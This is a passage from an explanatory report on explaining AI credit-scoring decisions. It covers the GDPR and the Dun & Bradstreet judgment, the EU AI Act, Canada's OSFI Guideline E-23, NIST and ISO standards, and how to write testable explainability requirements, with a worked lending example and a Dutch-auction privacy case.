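| Equal approval rates and equal reliability of approvals | Mathematical for a perfect model when groups repay at different rates | Approving everyone who would repay gives unequal rates |
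| Counterfactuals and protection against copying | Partly mathematical | Every accurate one locates part of the boundary, but the builder chooses how many to give and how exact they are |
| Private training and unchanged explanations | Partly mathematical | Privacy limits what a model can learn from each person, but the loss depends on the method and the amount of data |
| Feature scores and hidden membership | Design choice | The leak depends on overfitting, the explanation method and what else the builder publishes |
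| Counterfactuals and a noisy copy of the model | Design choice | The builder can explain the model that decides |
| Useful explanations and protection against fraud | Mostly a design choice | The builder decides who receives which explanation |
| Explanations and equal fidelity across groups | Design choice, as far as anyone has shown | Fidelity depends on the method and on the data used to fit it |

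## What do laws and published guidelines ask of a builder?

Builders decide how to resolve many of the conflicts between explanations and other properties, but the law restricts some of their choices. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years it was unclear how much information a refused applicant could demand under this right.

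### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The most detailed answer so far comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company replied that, because of a trade secret, it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. It had given her only a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". There were clear signs that this information was wrong, since it showed CK to have very good credit.

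An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that CK already had enough information. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company still owed CK: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much.

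The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company *actually applied* to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision, and a company can't use the complexity of its system to avoid this duty. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. The main item on the expert's list would therefore not have met the standard on its own.

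The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the refused applicant that it used their income, debts and payment record, and that a clean record would have led to approval but lower debt alone would not. A national court would decide whether this is enough in a particular case.

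The words "actually applied" also affect the choice of method. A surrogate that disagrees with the lender's model about an applicant probably doesn't describe what the lender applied, however readable it is.

A company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, such as how a lender's model works, or other people's personal data. But it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

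The right covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a supplier's score of 580, the applicant can therefore ask the supplier for an explanation.

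### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), though the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. Under the Act, a *provider* develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and a *deployer* uses it. A lender that builds its own model and uses it is both provider and deployer. Four articles of the Act deal with explanations.

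| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the article requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities | Technical documentation, including the system's design, logic and performance |
| 13 | Provider | Deployers | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, with instructions |
| 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output and override or stop it |
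| 86 | Deployer | People affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider's instructions to cover accuracy and foreseeable risks, but they need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could therefore argue that it complies by documenting what a score of 0.65 means for the chance of repayment, without supplying any feature scores.

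The right in the European Commission's *Article 86* is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, such as a loan officer's refusal after reading the score. It applies only if the applicant considers that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The article doesn't mention contesting the decision, but the European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must make an effective challenge possible.

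These duties were due to take effect for credit scoring on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer postponed most of them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The amended text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, postpones Articles 11, 13 and 14 and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

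Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026, but it doesn't help applicants yet. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides on the draft amendment, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody has to comply with Article 86 before then. The final amendment has the same structure, so this reasoning should still hold.

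Some applicants may have to wait longer. Under Article 111, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers a high-risk system already in service on the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that launches its model in November 2027 could stay outside the Act, and its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR, until it significantly changes the model's design. The article doesn't settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

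### Canada's rule for banks and insurers

Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), treats explainability as part of risk management. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers every kind of model that federally regulated banks and insurers use, with stricter expectations for riskier models.

The guideline covers explainability at four points in a model's life. Before development, the model's owner considers how explainable an advanced model needs to be. The institution then sets explainability requirements for development, which may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, other regulations and its effect on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers checks that the outputs are explainable enough for the intended use. At deployment, the institution reviews the requirements again and makes sure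 explanations reach the right people.

OSFI sets no minimum for any of this, and its guideline gives a refused customer no right to an explanation. The guideline defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, including damage to an institution's reputation. Customers therefore benefit only indirectly, since a badly explained refusal matters mainly when it could hurt the bank's finances or reputation.

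The guideline is stricter about suppliers. During the consultation, institutions asked about opaque models from outside and vendors that refuse to share documentation. Munipalle replied, in a letter published with *Guideline E-23*, that there would be no exceptions for either. Institutions may set a policy that allows limited use of a model before it is validated, but they remain responsible for getting adequate documentation. A Canadian bank therefore couldn't excuse an unexplained score of 580 by saying that the model came from a supplier.

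### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

None of these rules names an explanation method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out from the AI Act which methods suit it best. They selected ten model-agnostic methods that at least 10 of 30 recent surveys mention, and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The properties fall into three groups:

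- *Faithfulness*: the explanation includes only features that matter, leaves out none that do, and covers the model's whole rationale.
- *Robustness*: it is stable under small changes and hard to manipulate.
- *Complexity*: it is short, or detailed, depending on the article.

The legal expert among them sorted the Act's demands, and the team then marked which properties each article requires. A mandatory property has a weight λ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The score for a group is the weighted average

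w = Σ<sub>s</sub> λ<sub>s</sub> · Score<sub>s</sub> / Σ<sub>s</sub> λ<sub>s</sub>

where Score<sub>s</sub> is the rating for property s divided by 5. The total is the plain average of the three groups. Methods that explain the wrong thing are excluded beforehand, so a partial dependence plot, which describes average behaviour, cannot compete for Article 86.

*Anchors*, for example, explains a decision with a short if–then rule. For Article 86, stability is mandatory and resistance to manipulation is partly required. Anchors is rated 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness score is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. The table shows the formula's results for six methods. RuleSHAP extracts rules using SHAP values, CEM looks for small sets of features whose presence or absence decides the outcome, and DiCE generates several different counterfactuals.

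| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Total for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Sovrano and colleagues list SHAP, Anchors and RuleSHAP as the top three, although CEM and DiCE tie with RuleSHAP. SHAP also comes first for Articles 13 and 14 together (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76).

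The result depends heavily on the ratings. ChatGPT-4o proposed the first set, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They tested the ranking by varying the legal weights by up to 0.2, and it held, but they didn't vary the ratings. Small changes to the ratings are enough to reorder the list. If DiCE's stability rating rose from 1 to 2, DiCE would move to second place for Article 86 with a score of 0.71. If SHAP's rating for detail fell from 3 to 2, SHAP would drop from first to third for Article 11.

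Two of the ratings are also debatable. SHAP gets full marks for including only features that matter, but Sundararajan and Najmi showed that its averaging version can give credit to features the model never uses. DiCE gets the lowest mark for stability because its search starts at random, but a lender whose model has few features can try every combination and get the same counterfactuals each time. If both ratings were 3, DiCE would lead with 0.76 and SHAP would have 0.73.

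A bigger problem is that none of the seven properties measures whether the explanation answers the applicant's question. The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP can predict such changes no better than guessing. Sovrano and colleagues suggest adding counterfactuals or simple rules for audiences that need something short. They also warn that a high score doesn't prove legal compliance. The filter that excludes unsuitable methods is probably more useful to a builder than the ranking.

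### Four steps for the lender

Laws mostly specify what a finished system must provide, but guidelines can help earlier, while a builder is still choosing the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recommend four steps from David Leslie's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* (2019), a guide that the Alan Turing Institute published for the UK public sector.

The builder first considers what the system is for, how complex an explanation its audience can use, how well existing systems perform, and how well their decisions can be explained. In the lender's case, a refusal can have serious consequences for the applicant, who needs an explanation they can act on. The builder compares the new model with whatever the lender uses now. If that is a loan officer who can give reasons, an opaque model would be worse for applicants even if it predicted defaults better.

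Next, the builder should prefer an interpretable model if one fits the task, the data and the risks. With three yes/no facts the choice is easy, because a points sheet can reproduce every decision of the original formula. With thirty features, the lender would have to use its own records to compare an interpretable model with an opaque one.

If the opaque model turns out to be clearly better, the builder's third task is to weigh its effects on ethics, fairness and safety, and to check whether explanation tools can reduce the harm. This involves examining the available methods, checking that they cover what the application needs, and writing a plan with a timetable and named responsibilities. The lender might plan to provide a counterfactual for every refusal and feature scores for its analysts, with one person responsible for measuring fidelity separately for each group of applicants. If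 no available method can show whether the model relies on postcodes as a proxy for race, the lender has a reason to go back to the points sheet.

Finally, the builder considers the abilities and limits of the people who will read the explanations. Since applicants can mistake Shapley values for advice on what to change, the lender should show draft explanations to real applicants and ask them what they would do next.

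The steps are in a sensible order, because choosing a readable model early can avoid much of the later work. But each step ends in a judgement, and Leslie's guide has no figure, for example, for how much accuracy a lender should give up for a model that people can read.

### NIST and ISO/IEC

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues) in 2021. The principles describe properties of a system rather than steps in building one:

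- *Explanation*: the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended recipients can understand them.
- *Explanation accuracy*: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle is deliberately weak. A lender could meet it with an unreadable or false reason, so the second and third principles separately require explanations to be understandable and accurate. Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy, because a lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower can still explain correctly how its model reached that result.

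Knowledge limits add a requirement that isn't explicit in the four steps. If the lender trained its model only on salaried employees, it should pass a self-employed applicant's application to a loan officer rather than score it and explain the score. Even an explanation that is faithful to the model could give the applicant false confidence that the model was fit to judge them.

International standards have come later. In 2025, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, which describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, such as developers, policymakers and end users, and the stages of a system's life at which each method applies. ISO uses technical specifications like this one for subjects that are still developing. The related vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important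 factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A list of feature scores fits this definition better than a counterfactual, which may name only one factor. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) covers transparency more broadly, with a taxonomy of the information that different groups need about an AI system.

A builder can use these documents as a shared vocabulary and a list of options, but following them doesn't by itself show compliance with the AI Act. The Act gives that role to European *harmonised standards*, which are voluntary and behind schedule.

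### What two careful lenders could still do differently

Two lenders could follow all of this guidance in good faith and still explain their refusals differently. One might give refused applicants a counterfactual, and the other might list the three features that lowered their score most. Both can argue that they have explained the main elements of the decision, as Article 86 requires. The Court's suggestion favours the counterfactual, but the Court did not make it compulsory.

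Two lenders could also set different standards of fidelity. The Court requires an account of what the company actually applied, and NIST requires a correct one, but neither provides a way to measure fidelity or a pass mark. A surrogate that matches the model on 95% of cases might satisfy one lender and not the other. Whichever standard applies, the applicants in the remaining 5% get a wrong explanation.

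Laws and guidelines would give the lenders little help in deciding whose needs come first. The AI Act sets separate minimum entitlements for authorities, deployers, overseers and affected people, but it doesn't rank these groups when one budget has to cover both an analyst's dashboard and letters to applicants. For Canadian banks, the order depends largely on the institution's own appetite for risk.

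The largest gap is in how to resolve conflicts between requirements. For conflicts involving trade secrets or other people's data, the Court lets an authority decide case by case. No comparable procedure exists for deciding whether to give an explanation that would help fraudsters, or whether to use a readable model that is slightly less accurate. OSFI lets an institution approve a model with known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them or if the people responsible justify its use, so somebody must at least give a reason.

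### Why general principles may still be better than detailed rules

The gaps are partly deliberate. OSFI's *Backgrounder* describes *Guideline E-23* as a set of principles that apply to any technology and prohibit no modelling approach, so that institutions can innovate. During the consultation, institutions asked how often to review their models. OSFI declined to set a frequency, saying it should depend on each model's risk.

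The expert's list in the Vienna case shows what can go wrong with detailed rules. A rule based on it would have made companies hand over a formula that most customers couldn't use and a list of scores that might expose other people's data. Detailed rules can also become outdated. If legislators had required a score for every input when SHAP appeared in 2017, a lender using a language model might now have to send applicants more than a hundred thousand numbers for a single letter. They would also have written that rule five years before the mathematical results on what such scores can't show.

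But vague duties also cause problems. CK won in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company owed her. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that delays in standards and guidance shaped the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk duties. Companies evidently needed more than principles to prepare. Small lenders probably suffer most from this uncertainty, because they can't afford lawyers to interpret "meaningful". The amendment lets firms with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million use a simplified form for Article 11 documentation, but it doesn't clarify what counts as a good explanation.

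The best compromise is probably to keep rules about the choice of explanation general and to write detailed rules only for requirements that apply to any method. A regulator could require a lender to run every counterfactual through the model that made the decision before sending it, and to record the model's version. Neither rule would need rewriting when a better explanation method appears.

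## How can explainability be specified together with other requirements?

A lender that has to balance explanations against privacy, secrecy and cost can do much of that work before anyone builds the system. Software engineers write down what a system must do (its functional *requirements*) and how well it must do it (its *quality requirements*, or non-functional requirements). For example, a functional requirement might be that the system sends every applicant a decision, and a quality requirement might be that the decision arrives within a minute. Engineers try to settle conflicts between requirements while the system is still easy to change.

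### Why explainability counts as a quality

Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, group explainability with speed and security. This makes sense because nobody can add it as a self-contained feature. It affects the lender's choice of model, record-keeping and letters, and it competes with other qualities for the same budget.

The definition in *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) also shows what a requirement has to specify. A system is explainable if some means can produce an explanation of a phenomenon X, with respect to an aspect Y, for a target group G in a context C. The explanation has to make any representative of G understand that aspect of X, where a representative is someone with the background knowledge and abilities typical of the group. For the lender, X could be a refusal, Y the reason for it, G the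 refused applicants, and C reading a letter at home.

If any of these is missing, nobody can test the requirement, so "the loan system shall be explainable" is as incomplete as "the loan system shall be fast". *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) likewise uses the example of a car's navigation system to conclude that a system is explainable only for certain aspects and certain groups.

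Later definitions differ over how much an explanation has to achieve. Leue and colleagues find one that requires an explanation only to contribute to understanding, since a single message rarely answers everything. They would accept this only if the contribution is measurable and the information is provably correct. Correctness is hard to prove for an approximation like LIME, but it is feasible for a counterfactual, which the lender can check against the model.

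### A catalogue of side effects

Engineers who add explanations to a system need to know how its other qualities will change. In *Exploring Explainability*, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) searched 229 papers for such effects and listed 57 qualities, marking the effect on each as positive, negative or both. They then asked seven requirements engineers to judge the effects without seeing these marks, and afterwards discussed the list with them.

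Most of the 57 have only one sign, usually a plus, and about a quarter have both. Those with only a minus include development cost, efficiency, real-time capability and trade secrets. The table gives some of the reasons. The lending example comes from *Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022), the longer journal version.

| Quality | How explanations can help | How they can harm |
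|---|---|---|
| Privacy | People notice which features are linked to sensitive facts and can remove them | The explanation may have to disclose sensitive facts |
| Security | Users understand the real protections and behave accordingly | Attackers learn how to game the system |
| Safety | Developers can meet safety standards more easily | Users get distracted at a critical moment |
| Maintainability | Developers understand the system's logic | The explanation component needs maintenance too |
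| Performance | Developers find ways to improve the system | Explanations take up time, memory and computing power |
| Adaptability | – | When lending rules change, the explanation module may have to change as well |
| Trade secrets | – | Companies have to reveal what they would rather keep |

The catalogue is useful as a checklist, since a team thinking about privacy may well forget maintainability. But a sign shows only that somebody has described an effect, not how large it is or when it occurs. The single minus sign for privacy covers both a letter that displays other borrowers' records and one that displays none. The experts also disagreed with the literature in places. They saw only harm to privacy and security, and they added a safety risk that the papers had not mentioned.

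### Recording effects in a softgoal graph

*Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2022), a review of 43 studies, reports that Köhl and colleagues proposed using a *softgoal graph* to model explainability alongside requirements it can conflict with, such as security and cost. The graph links the effects on these requirements to design options, which is more precise than linking them to explainability as a whole.

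A softgoal is a goal with no sharp line between success and failure, such as "applicants understand refusals". Each softgoal is a node in the graph. Engineers break it down into narrower goals until they reach options they could build, then draw arrows from each option to every goal it affects. An arrow marked ++ means the option is enough to achieve the goal, + that it helps, − that it hurts, and −− that it rules the goal out. The table below shows what the arrows might look like for the lender. A zero means no direct effect, and the formula's zero assumes that someone wrote the formula by hand.

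| Design option | Applicants understand refusals | Other borrowers' records stay private | The model stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the full formula | + for people used to formulas | 0 | −− |
| Show the five past loans that influenced the refusal most | + | −− | − |
| Send every counterfactual | + | 0 | −− if the model is simple |
| Send one counterfactual | + | 0 | − |

Only the last option avoids a −−. The table also shows that "counterfactuals" was too broad a category, because sending one counterfactual affects secrecy differently from sending all of them. The graph can't show whether a small loss of secrecy is worth a modest gain in understanding. The marks have no common unit, so adding them up would be meaningless, and the reliability of each mark depends on the evidence for it.

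### When to analyse trade-offs

Chazette and colleagues, who interviewed the 19 practitioners about a self-driving car, also reviewed 79 papers and combined the results into six activities:

1. *Vision definition*: decide whether explanations add enough value to justify their cost.
2. *Stakeholder analysis*: find out who needs explanations and what for.
3. *Back-end analysis*: check whether people can understand the model as it stands, and which kinds of explanation are practicable for it.
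4. *Trade-off analysis*: work out how those explanations would affect other qualities.
5. *Explainability design*: choose the wording, timing and medium, and try them out on prototypes.
6. *Evaluation*: test with users whether the explanations work.

The first four activities belong to requirements engineering, so the team examines conflicts before it designs any explanations. Trade-off analysis comes after back-end analysis because the lender must know whether it has a points sheet or a neural network before it can tell whether an explanation takes a millisecond or a minute, or how much of the model a counterfactual discloses. Teams can repeat activities, and they will probably need to, because a prototype often reveals a conflict that nobody noticed earlier.

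Of the 19 practitioners, 16 recommended rough prototypes such as paper mock-ups. The lender could do this cheaply by showing applicants draft letters before writing any software. But nobody had tried the whole process on a real project.

### An auction that has to be explainable and private

Trade-off analysis sometimes finds two requirements that look incompatible. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) shows how a program can check whether a design satisfies both. Its main example is a *Dutch auction*, in which the price starts high and drops at every step until somebody bids. The first bidder wins, and if several people place the first bid at the same step, the winner is chosen from among them at random.

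Suppose an auction has three bidders. Bidder 2 bids at step 2, Bidders 1 and 3 bid at step 3, and Bidder 2 wins. Bidder 1 wants to know what they could have done differently. A bid at step 1 would have won, and a bid at step 2 would have tied with Bidder 2 and might have won. Whether Bidder 1 can work this out depends on what information about the auction is available to them.

In the *blind* version, Bidder 1 sees only their own bids, their own result and whether the auction is open. To them, this auction looks exactly like one in which Bidder 2 bid at step 1, and in that case a bid at step 2 would have been too late. So Bidder 1 can't tell what would have helped.

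In the *public* version, everyone sees every bid. Bidder 1 now has the answer, but also knows exactly what Bidder 2 did.

The *explained* version differs from the blind one only in that everyone gets a signal when the first bid comes in. The signal doesn't reveal who made the bid. Bidder 1 learns that the first bid came at step 2, which is all they need to know, and either of the other two bidders could have made it.

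Finkbeiner and colleagues write both requirements in one logical language. Slightly simplified, they are

explainability: □ [ (the auction has just closed ∧ Bidder 1 lost) → ∃X K<sub>1</sub>(X caused the loss) ]

privacy: □ ¬K<sub>1</sub>(Bidder 2 is bidding)

The box □ means "at every step", ∃X means "there is an X", ¬ means "not", and K<sub>1</sub> means "Bidder 1 knows". X is a pattern in Bidder 1's own bids, such as "no bid at steps 1 and 2". Bidder 1 *knows* something if it holds in every possible run of the auction that would have looked the same to them so far.

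This definition of knowledge explains the conflict. The loss is explainable only if runs with different causes look different to Bidder 1, but Bidder 2's privacy requires some runs in which Bidder 2 bids to look the same as runs in which Bidder 2 doesn't. The signal can satisfy both requirements because what Bidder 1 should have done doesn't depend on who bid first.

The program checked each version with two to five bidders, taking at most 10.4 seconds per requirement. The table shows the results for three or more bidders.

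| Version | Bidder 1 knows what they could have done | Bidder 1 knows how the others' bids caused the loss | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | Yes |
| Public | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explained | Yes | No | Yes |

With only two bidders, the explained version fails the privacy requirement, because if the signal comes when Bidder 1 hasn't bid, Bidder 1 can infer that Bidder 2 has. A designer could easily miss this, which is a good reason to have a program check every case.

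A signal doesn't always help. In another of their examples, players each choose heads or tails and win together only if all the coins match. A player gets a signal when theirs was the only coin that didn't match, so they know a different choice would have won. But they then also know what everyone else chose. No signal could avoid this, because the other choice would have won only if everyone else had made it.

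### What formal checking can and cannot cover

Within its limits, a formal check is much stronger than a test because it covers every possible run. But it needs a model of the system with a finite number of states, and Finkbeiner and colleagues' prototype handled systems with up to several thousand. Their auction model grows exponentially with the number of bidders. A lender could model who sees which letter, but the method is far from able to handle a deep neural network. The result also applies only to the model, so it is of little use if the programmers built something else.

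The logic models people as perfect reasoners. In the explained auction, Bidder 1 "knows" what would have helped because it follows from the signal and the rules, but a real bidder may never work it out. The check therefore shows that the necessary information reaches somebody, but someone else still has to put that information into words and test whether people understand it.

The privacy requirement is also narrower than it sounds. It forbids only certainty, so it holds even if Bidder 2 always bids early and Bidder 1 is 95% sure that Bidder 2 placed the bid. It also covers only what Bidder 1 can learn alone. If Bidder 1 hears from Bidder 3 that Bidder 3 hadn't bid yet when the signal came, the two of them together know that Bidder 2 had. Engineers who want to rule out these cases have to write further requirements.

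### Guidelines for writing the requirement

Most teams write requirements in ordinary sentences, which can be poorly written. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) collected 24 properties of a good requirement from the literature and checked them against interviews with three developers. After merging or dropping a few, they had 20 practitioners rate the remaining properties and turned ten of these properties into a guideline.

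| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms, not "fast" or "intuitive" |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
| Understandability | Use plain language and the same word for the same thing |
| Verifiability | Give criteria that someone can measure, such as times or percentages |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
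| Singularity | Put one aspect in each requirement and split up long "and" chains |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "good" or "attractive" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and spell out abbreviations |
| Completeness | State the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome |

The practitioners also rated correctness highly, but the guideline leaves it out because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether a requirement matches what people need. This is a large but honest omission. Several of the ten qualities in the guideline overlap, and nearly all of them apply to any kind of requirement. The guideline is much more useful for writing down an explainability requirement than for deciding what it should include.

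Obaidi and colleagues built the guideline into a tool in which a language model, GPT-4o-mini, drafts a requirement, scores it on each property and suggests changes. Six engineers each wrote three requirements by hand and three with the tool. The average time was 23.5% shorter with the tool, at 1 minute 25 seconds compared with 1 minute 51 seconds by hand. Eighteen developers then rated how well written the requirements were and how well they could implement them. Neither rating differed significantly between the two methods.

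The time saving is weak evidence for the tool. Everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the gain may come from practice. The result also only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and with six people it could easily have missed it. The lack of a significant difference in quality doesn't show that the quality was equal, because a study with 18 raters can miss a moderate difference. Saving 26 seconds is also very little compared with the time it takes to find out what applicants need to know.

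The two lowest-rated requirements from the tool are probably more instructive than the averages. One was for explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand, but it didn't name the confusing parts or include any way to check the result. The other was for "error-free quantity information for juices" in a shopping list. It shows that tidy wording can hide a failure to understand the problem, because it described a bug that had nothing to do with explanations.

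The study distinguishes three ways to respond to a need for explanation, and a team can use this distinction without any tool. The team can reply to the user, add an explanation to the product, or change the system so that the question no longer comes up. For example, if applicants keep asking what counts as a late payment, the lender may do better to define the term on the application form than to explain it in every refusal.

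### Guidelines for writing the explanation

*Writing Better Software Explanations* (Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate guideline for the text that users read. The guideline was developed for replies to app reviews and draws on 11 publications, interviews with three users and a survey of 17 more. It recommends short, concrete and neutral texts that answer the question, with frequent paragraph breaks and a named person or team to contact. It advises against emojis, humour and advertising.

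The guideline also sets a target of 40 to 49 on the Flesch scale, which uses word and sentence length to estimate how easy a text is to read. Higher scores mean easier texts. The guideline describes this range as roughly newspaper level, but on the usual English version of the scale, scores below 50 count as difficult, so a lender writing to the general public should probably aim higher.

Six practitioners from one company tested a similar writing tool. They were 24.4% faster with it on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Seventeen users then each compared 12 pairs of explanations. In these 204 comparisons, they preferred the version written with the tool 117 times and the other version 54 times, with 33 ties. Their satisfaction ratings for the two versions also differed significantly.

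These users judged how satisfied they were with the wording, but they didn't have to show that they understood the explanations. The practitioners had also received the facts in advance, so the study provides little evidence about whether the tool makes explanations more correct. People can be satisfied with a false explanation, so the lender should use this guideline for style and test comprehension and fidelity separately.

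### From one sentence to a testable requirement

The lender can now replace "the loan system shall be explainable" with the eight requirements in the table, each with its own test. The numbers are examples, and a real lender would have to justify its own.

| Aspect | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Refused applicants understand the letter without any knowledge of statistics | At least 87 of 100 past applicants can say what change would have brought approval, and whether lower debt alone would have been enough |
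| Trigger | The system produces a letter for every automated refusal, without waiting for a request | The daily numbers of refusals and letters match |
| Content | The letter names the facts that the model used, gives one smallest change that would have led to approval, and states how long this holds | A program finds all three items in every letter |
| Form | The letter has at most 120 words, uses fixed sentences and names a team to contact | A program compares each letter with the template |
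| Fidelity | The model version that refused the application approves it after the stated change, and refuses it after every smaller one | A program runs the altered applications before the letter goes out |
| Response time | The letter is ready within one minute of the refusal in 99% of cases | The system's logs show the times |
| Other people's data | The letter contains nothing from other people's records | The program that writes letters has no access to those records, and a membership attack does no better with the letters than with the decisions alone |
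| The model | No single letter reveals how the model would decide every possible case | An analyst tries to work out the full rule from each type of letter |

For the applicant with a high income, heavy debts and some late payments, the letter could read:

> We have refused your loan application. We looked at your income, your debts and your payment record. We would have approved it if your payment record had been clean, with no other change. Lower debts alone would not have been enough. This holds for applications until 30 June. If you have questions or think we have made a mistake, you can contact our lending team.

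The audience test requires 87 correct answers out of 100 because a sample can, by chance, score higher than all applicants would. If only 80% of all applicants would understand the letter, the chance of getting at least 87 correct answers would be less than 5%. A pass is therefore good evidence that more than 80% understand it.

Under the content requirement, an explanation must state a change that would have altered the decision, rather than list important facts. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations that only identify which attributes mattered from those that also show how the system used them. "Your payment record counted against you" only identifies an attribute, so the applicant might still not know whether a clean record would have been enough.

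The requirements also need a rule for failures. If the fidelity check fails or the program finds no change that works, the letter is not sent, and a loan officer explains the decision within one working day. Without such a rule, an engineer under pressure to meet the one-minute limit might skip the check.

### One conflict and how the lender records it

Suppose the first draft of the content requirement called for *every* minimal change that would have led to approval, so that applicants could choose the easiest. This would conflict with the requirement to protect the model.

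An applicant with a low income, heavy debts and some late payments, (0,0,0), would have to change more than one of these to be approved. Either a high income and a clean record or low debt and a clean record would be enough. If a letter lists both options, a reader who assumes that better facts never count against an applicant can predict the decision in all eight possible cases. The lender approves people with a clean record who also have a high income or low debt, and refuses everyone else.

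If the letter gives only one of the pairs, two of the eight cases stay uncertain. But the lender might pick a pair that doesn't help the applicant. For example, an applicant who can't raise their income gains nothing from reading that a high income and a clean record would have been enough.

The auction suggests looking for the least information that still answers this person's question. The lender could ask on the application form which facts the applicant expects to be able to change, and use the answer to choose between equally small changes. An applicant who ticks debts and payment record would then read about low debt and a clean record. The lender keeps a record of the decision with the requirements:

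| Entry | What the lender writes down |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Giving every smallest change reveals the model's full rule |
| Evidence | One letter to an applicant of type (0,0,0) settles all eight cases |
| Rejected options | List every change; pick one at random |
| Decision | Give one change, and prefer one that the applicant has marked as possible |
| Accepted costs | Some applicants never hear of an alternative, and people who compare letters or reapply with different answers can learn more of the rule |
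| Exception | The data protection authority and the courts can see the whole formula |
| Responsible | The head of lending, after advice from the privacy and security teams |
| Review | When the model changes, or when more than 5% of refused applicants say that the stated change is impossible for them |

A lender whose model uses thirty features would face a milder version of this conflict, because one letter could reveal only a small part of the rule. So the lender might give two or three changes instead of one, and the next team could see from the record why the limit was set.
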